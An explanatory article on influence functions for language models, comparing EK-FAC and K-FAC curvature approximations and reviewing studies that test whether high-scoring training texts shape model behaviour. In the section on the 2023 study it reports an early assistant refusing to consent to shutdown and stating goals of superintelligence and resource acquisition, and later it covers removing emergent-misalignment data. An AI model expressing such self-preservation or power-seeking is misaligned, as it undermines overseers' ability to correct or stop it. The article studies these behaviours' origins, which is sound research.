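A layer with two inputs and one output shows why the correction matters. Suppose its input is e₁ = (1, 0) with probability 0.8 and e₂ = (0, 1) with probability 0.2. The squared pseudo-gradient g² is 1 for e₁ and 9 for e₂, so the rarer input produces larger gradients. The true curvature block is

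diag(0.8 × 1, 0.2 × 9) = diag(0.8, 1.8)

K-FAC averages the inputs and the gradients separately, which gives A = diag(0.8, 0.2) and S = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. Their product is diag(2.08, 0.52), so K-FAC treats the first weight as the more steeply curved one, when it is actually the second. Since A is already diagonal, Q is the identity matrix, and EK-FAC's mean squares are the true values, 0.8 and 1.8.

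Let λ = 0.13, a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, and let the query gradient be −∇f = (1, 1), which already includes the minus sign from the score. Two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| | EK-FAC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for the two weights | 0.8 and 1.8 | 2.08 and 0.52 |
| Score of the example with gradient (1, 0) | 1/0.93 = 1.08 | 1/2.21 = 0.45 |
| Score of the example with gradient (0, 1) | 1/1.93 = 0.52 | 1/0.65 = 1.54 |

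The two methods rank the examples in opposite orders. However, this case favors EK-FAC because K-FAC's eigenvectors happen to be correct. EK-FAC uses the same eigenvectors even when they are wrong, and it does not account for any remaining correlation between directions.

### Adapting the method to transformers

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights and treated all other weights as fixed. MLP layers contain most of a transformer's weights, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there, but the researchers acknowledge that they probably missed some influence that passes through the attention layers.

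As in other layers that reuse their weights, an MLP layer's pseudo-gradient is a sum, Σ aₜ ⊗ gₜ, over the T tokens in a sequence. The curvature would be T times that of a single token if the terms were independent with mean zero, and T² times if they were identical. For the study's 512-token sequences, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. Real directions probably fall between these cases. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammar may be nearly independent across tokens, while those related to a text's topic are correlated over long distances.

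*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* fits A and S as if tokens were independent, finds the eigenvectors, and then estimates the eigenvalues from the complete summed pseudo-gradients. The estimated curvature along each eigenvector is therefore unbiased, even though the independence assumption used to find the eigenvectors is doubtful. The paper sets λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue.

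EK-FAC has to store Q_A, Q_S and the eigenvalues. Relative to the layer's own weights, the extra memory is

(M² + P² + MP)/MP = M/P + P/M + 1

For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, this takes 5.25 times the memory of the weights. For the model with 52 billion weights, Grosse and colleagues also divided A and S into two independent blocks each, which lowers the memory in this example to 3.125 times that of the weights. In tests on a smaller model, this division only slightly changed the influence scores.

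With the inverse product this cheap, the training gradients become the bottleneck. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- For some queries, they used TF-IDF, a standard keyword-matching technique, to select 10,000 candidate sequences. This is fast but biased, since it can exclude texts that are related in meaning and share few words with the query.
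- For others, they searched unfiltered text and shared each training gradient among many queries. To fit the queries in memory, they compressed each preconditioned query gradient to a matrix of rank 32, with negligible error in the scores.

Treating layers as independent has a useful side effect here, because the total score is then a sum of separate scores for each layer.

### Tests against the PBRF

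Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF because retraining large models would have taken far too much computation. The small-scale tests used two regression datasets (Concrete and Energy), two datasets of small greyscale images (MNIST and FashionMNIST) and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The networks had two hidden layers, except for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they picked a random test example, scored 500 random training examples by their influence on its loss, and correlated the scores with the PBRF. They repeated this ten times with different test examples.

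The baselines were LiSSA and a plain inner product of the two gradients, which is equivalent to replacing G with the identity matrix. EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated better with the PBRF than the inner product did on every task, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. Grosse and colleagues describe EK-FAC as orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries, even including the time to fit the factors. The advantage depends on the number of queries because LiSSA repeats its work for each one.

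The results were similar for five queries on a language model with 810 million weights, although the researchers could only approximate the PBRF at that size. They also compared the sequences that ranked highest among 100,000 candidates. For a query about measuring inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 for the inner product. A keyword search could do as well, so this is only a basic check. The tests against the PBRF are more convincing evidence that EK-FAC solves the stated mathematical problem, but they don't show that the PBRF predicts what happens in training.

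### Does better curvature improve attribution?

Two studies from 2025 used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare influence scores with the results of retraining. To calculate the LDS, researchers draw random halves of the training set, retrain the model several times on each, and average the models' outputs to reduce noise. They then add up the influence scores of the examples in each half and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs. A perfect method would score 1.

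*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested five curvature matrices on small networks that classify 8 × 8 images of digits, with 5,000 models trained per setting. More accurate curvature generally gave better attribution. The exact Hessian was about as good as G or slightly better, followed by G with independent layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows each step from the Hessian to K-FAC for a network with eight layers. Each cell gives the step's share of the total curvature error, then its share of the total loss in LDS.

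| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| G to independent layers | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
| Independent layers to EK-FAC | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

Replacing EK-FAC's eigenvalues with K-FAC's thus accounts for 41% to 60% of the curvature error, which supports using the correction. But the largest errors don't always lower LDS the most. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), replacing the Hessian with G caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the drop in LDS. Hong and colleagues used no damping and instead discarded directions with almost no curvature, so the proportions might differ in practice. They also caution that the ranking may not hold for larger models or transformers.

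Wang and colleagues took a different approach with ASTRA, an algorithm that combines EK-FAC with LiSSA-type iterations. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's answer u, checks it against G on a batch of data, and uses EK-FAC again to scale the correction:

u ← u − α(G_EK + λI)⁻¹[(G̃ + λI)u − ∇f]

G_EK is EK-FAC's approximation of G. It evens out the curvatures, so a few hundred steps are enough instead of thousands. The iterations have to run separately for each query, but this adds little to the total computation when the search covers a large training set.

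The tests covered regression, image classification and OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, which the researchers fine-tuned 1,000 times for the comparison. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on a convolutional network, where EK-FAC relies on extra assumptions about positions in the image. EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6, though some of that gain may come from the averaging.

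These gains seem to conflict with Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error is small. The discrepancy probably arises because Bae and colleagues compared single retraining runs, in which random differences can outweigh every other effect. LDS averages over many runs, so errors in the curvature become visible. Wang and colleagues also found that removing low-curvature directions made the scores markedly worse. Strong damping suppresses those directions, so it can make the calculation more stable while discarding useful information.

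Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and their results may not carry over to practical interventions on larger ones. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion weights and found that deleting or upweighting examples chosen by EK-FAC influence had weak and inconsistent effects.

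## What the 2023 study found and how later tests bear on it

Grosse and colleagues worked with Anthropic, an AI company, to find the pretraining texts that most influenced particular responses from language models. They studied four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Some queries were simple sentences to complete, but many others came from conversations with an early version of Anthropic's AI assistant, including one in which the assistant refused to consent to being shut down.

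The assistant was larger than any of the four models and had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further to shape how it responds. The four models had only been pretrained. The results therefore concern how a model became able to give a response, rather than why the assistant gave that response instead of another.

### How the search worked

The keyword filter that picked 10,000 candidates for some queries was a variant of BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The filter is biased towards shared wording. It also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference between two lists of influential texts might come from the filter instead of the model.

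For most experiments, the researchers instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. They compressed the query gradients to rank 32 so that hundreds of queries could fit in memory and share this scan. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces a query gradient from 4 million entries to 32 × (1,000 + 4,000), or 160,000.

Ten million sequences were only a fraction of the pretraining data, so the search probably missed some texts with higher scores. To judge how many sequences were enough, the researchers fitted a curve to the highest scores in a sample. They then estimated that, for most queries, they would have to search about 5 million sequences to find ten that scored as high as the keyword filter's ten best.

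The paper's main text doesn't name the software used for these calculations. It describes K-FAC as a mathematical method and gives no indication that the researchers used Google's TensorFlow library.

### What the influential texts had in common

In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but no single text dominated. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the completion by e, or about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1, an increase of about 11%, were rare, and none of the eight queries in this analysis had a sequence that scored above 1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these responses from many texts together. When queries quoted famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, the highest-scoring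 texts contained the same words, but the researchers found no clear copying in the assistant's ordinary responses.

The matches became more abstract as the models grew. In the shutdown query, the assistant says it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man near death in a desert.

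The researchers also translated this query into Korean and Turkish and rescored the ten English sequences with the most influence on the original. Those sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

These examples are striking, but the researchers usually left out sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. The published examples may therefore look more coherent than the raw rankings. The researchers don't know whether such sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence.

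On average, influence was spread almost evenly across the largest model's layers, but the distribution varied with the type of query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and famous quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics and programming. Counting only the middle third of the layers gave the most abstract matches. For example, the most influential text for a query about measuring inflation discussed several economic indicators without mentioning the consumer price index. Earlier studies often used only the final layer to save computation, which would miss much of this.

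The most surprising result was that influence depended on word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test this, the researchers invented a country, Astrobia, and a first president, Zorald Pfaff. Training sentences that mentioned the office before the name strongly influenced a query about this fact, even when they were worded differently. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply. Deleting the presidency from those sentences made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

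Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a transformer's lower layers are the first to represent words it has already read, while its upper layers form its detailed prediction of the next word. Learning to predict "George Washington" after "first President" would then change different weights from learning the reverse. However, influence functions describe only small changes around the final weights, so full training might still teach a model to reverse a fact.

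### Role-play as imitation

In some queries, the assistant spoke like a dangerous AI. When one query asked about its goals, it said it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire as many resources as possible. For the largest model, the training texts that most influenced this response were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues interpret the behaviour as imitation of examples and descriptions in the training data. They found no near-identical sentences, so the imitation would have to be fairly abstract.

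They consider this only weak evidence against the alternative, that the model was planning how to achieve a goal. If it had learned to plan, the influence might be spread across so many texts that none would stand out. That caution seems right, since ranking individual texts is a poor way to detect a skill with thousands of small sources.

### Do high-scoring texts contain the relevant information?

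These interpretations assume that high-scoring texts taught the model the behaviour in question. For facts, the evidence is mixed. Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. According to a summary in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), documents that supported the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The method might have missed the right documents, or the models might have learned the facts from other texts.

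Sindlinger and colleagues ran an experiment where they knew more about where the behaviour came from. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and split a corpus into sentences with and without it. They trained one model on the full corpus and a second on only the sentences without the property. They kept a test question only if the first model answered it correctly and the second did not, which indicates that the removed sentences made the difference. They then checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

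The models resembled GPT-2 and learned from between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the wrong one. They compared four methods:

- K-FAC, without the eigenvalue correction.
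- TrackStar, a 2025 method by Chang and colleagues that estimates curvature from compressed gradients. It uses the training labels, so its matrix is a form of the empirical Fisher.
- Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature matrix.
- BM25, the keyword formula.

The table gives results for the models with the most training data. The last column shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the property, for the best of the three gradient-based methods. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the grammar questions and almost zero on the facts.

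| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negation ("not … anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Word order in "which" questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
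| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC was the best gradient-based method for all four grammatical properties. TrackStar was slightly better for facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns and tied with the best method on "which" questions, but did worse on everything else. Its perfect score is probably an artifact of the test, because the two versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun, so a keyword search for that difference returns sentences with the right pronoun.

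Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn which pronouns go with "boy". For facts about two entities, such as Paris and France, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of them, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one might make an answer more likely in general without teaching the fact. The researchers also blame scaling all gradients to the same length, which favours very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

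The results for facts are less reliable than those for grammar. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia. All the results come from one type of model and one training run per setting. Someone investigating a real response also usually has no matching wrong version to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts and two of the grammatical properties, but not for reflexives or words that need a negation.

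Sindlinger and colleagues omitted the eigenvalue correction because it barely helped. In a smaller test on the four grammatical properties, an average of 56.1% of the top ten sentences had the right property with the correction and 55.9% without it. Their fastest version of K-FAC scored 54.1%. That version combines each Kronecker factor with the compression step, which can't be done with corrected eigenvalues because they no longer split into two factors. Hong and colleagues had found larger benefits from the correction, but they measured how well the scores predicted the effects of retraining instead.

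In the smaller test, the 2023 study's batching method with rank-32 queries produced scores that had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other versions, although it found nearly as many relevant sentences. The comparison covered just 16 sentence pairs per property, and the other versions compress gradients too, so it is unclear which scores are closer to the exact ones.

### Removing influential text and retraining

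A high-scoring text can look relevant without having affected the model much. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring sentences mattered by removing them and retraining from scratch. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models, each with 67 million weights, using about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, ranked the rest with EK-FAC, and removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus.

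For every phenomenon in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 sentences that directly contained the phenomenon. The researchers could test the latter for five phenomena.

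The effect was also specific to the phenomenon tested. Removing the influential sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the removed sentences were influential for a different phenomenon. This is the best evidence so far that EK-FAC scores can identify text that matters in training. However, the models were tiny, and accuracy fell most on phenomena they had barely learned.

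The result contrasts with the weak effects that Luo and colleagues found when they deleted or upweighted examples during fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a fine-tuned model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, whereas Dai and colleagues changed all of their models' training data. Dai and colleagues also removed tens of thousands of sentences at once, which suits a method that finds many small influences.

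### Repeated facts and confident predictions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so that they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of those documents appeared in its top 50. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the query made EK-FAC's rankings worse. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

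The researchers trace much of the problem to the loss. They replaced cross-entropy, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The two gradients are related by

∇L_cross-entropy = (1 − p) ∇L_log-odds

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, cross-entropy shrinks its gradient to 1% of the log-odds gradient. After training, the model is often most confident about the tokens that state a fact, so they contribute little to a document's score. Using log-odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one difficult setting, a plain inner product of gradients, without a curvature matrix, went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them.

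This is much better at finding sources, but it changes what the score means. If a model already predicts a token with 99% confidence, more training on that token would change the weights very little, so the ordinary influence function correctly gives it a low score. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change now, so they don't directly show where the model learned a fact in the past.

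### Influence without a curvature matrix

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a matrix. They add noise to a trained model's weights while continuing to train it, which gives many slightly different versions of the model. For each version, they record the loss ℓ on a training example and the quantity φ that they want to explain, such as the loss on a query. The influence is

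−Cov(ℓ, φ)

where Cov is the covariance across versions. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the loss on the query. To a first approximation, this gives the same answer as a damped influence function, but it can also capture more complicated interactions between weights. It works for any type of layer.

On a set of small colour photographs, the method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million weights, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling good versions of the weights. On the largest language models they tested, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. But that test used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, which left little room to offset the time EK-FAC takes to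 fit its factors. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much computation, so they did not check the method's accuracy against retraining there.

### A safety application

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores could find the examples responsible. They fine-tuned two language models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, on datasets that were half harmless and half misaligned, then removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned again. Removing those examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting, as rated by another language model.

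The researchers also replaced the usual query, a single response, with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as "evil". They still used EK-FAC for the curvature. This version worked best on all four datasets in their main test, probably because a single response contains many details unrelated to the trait.

A much simpler method was often about as good as standard influence functions. It measures how strongly each example activates the trait direction and needs no gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for the influence function, so EK-FAC may not be worth the extra computation for filtering data by a known trait.

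### Software for influence scores

Researchers can now compute these scores with existing packages. Kronfluence computes influence with damped EK-FAC, and Dai and colleagues used it to rank their Wikipedia sentences. Bergson, which Quirke and colleagues described in 2026, supports several methods, so users can compare them on the same model. Sindlinger and colleagues used it for K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity. Like Bergson's developers, they left out the part of the original TrackStar formula that rescales gradients using optimizer statistics, so their results may not exactly match those of the original method.
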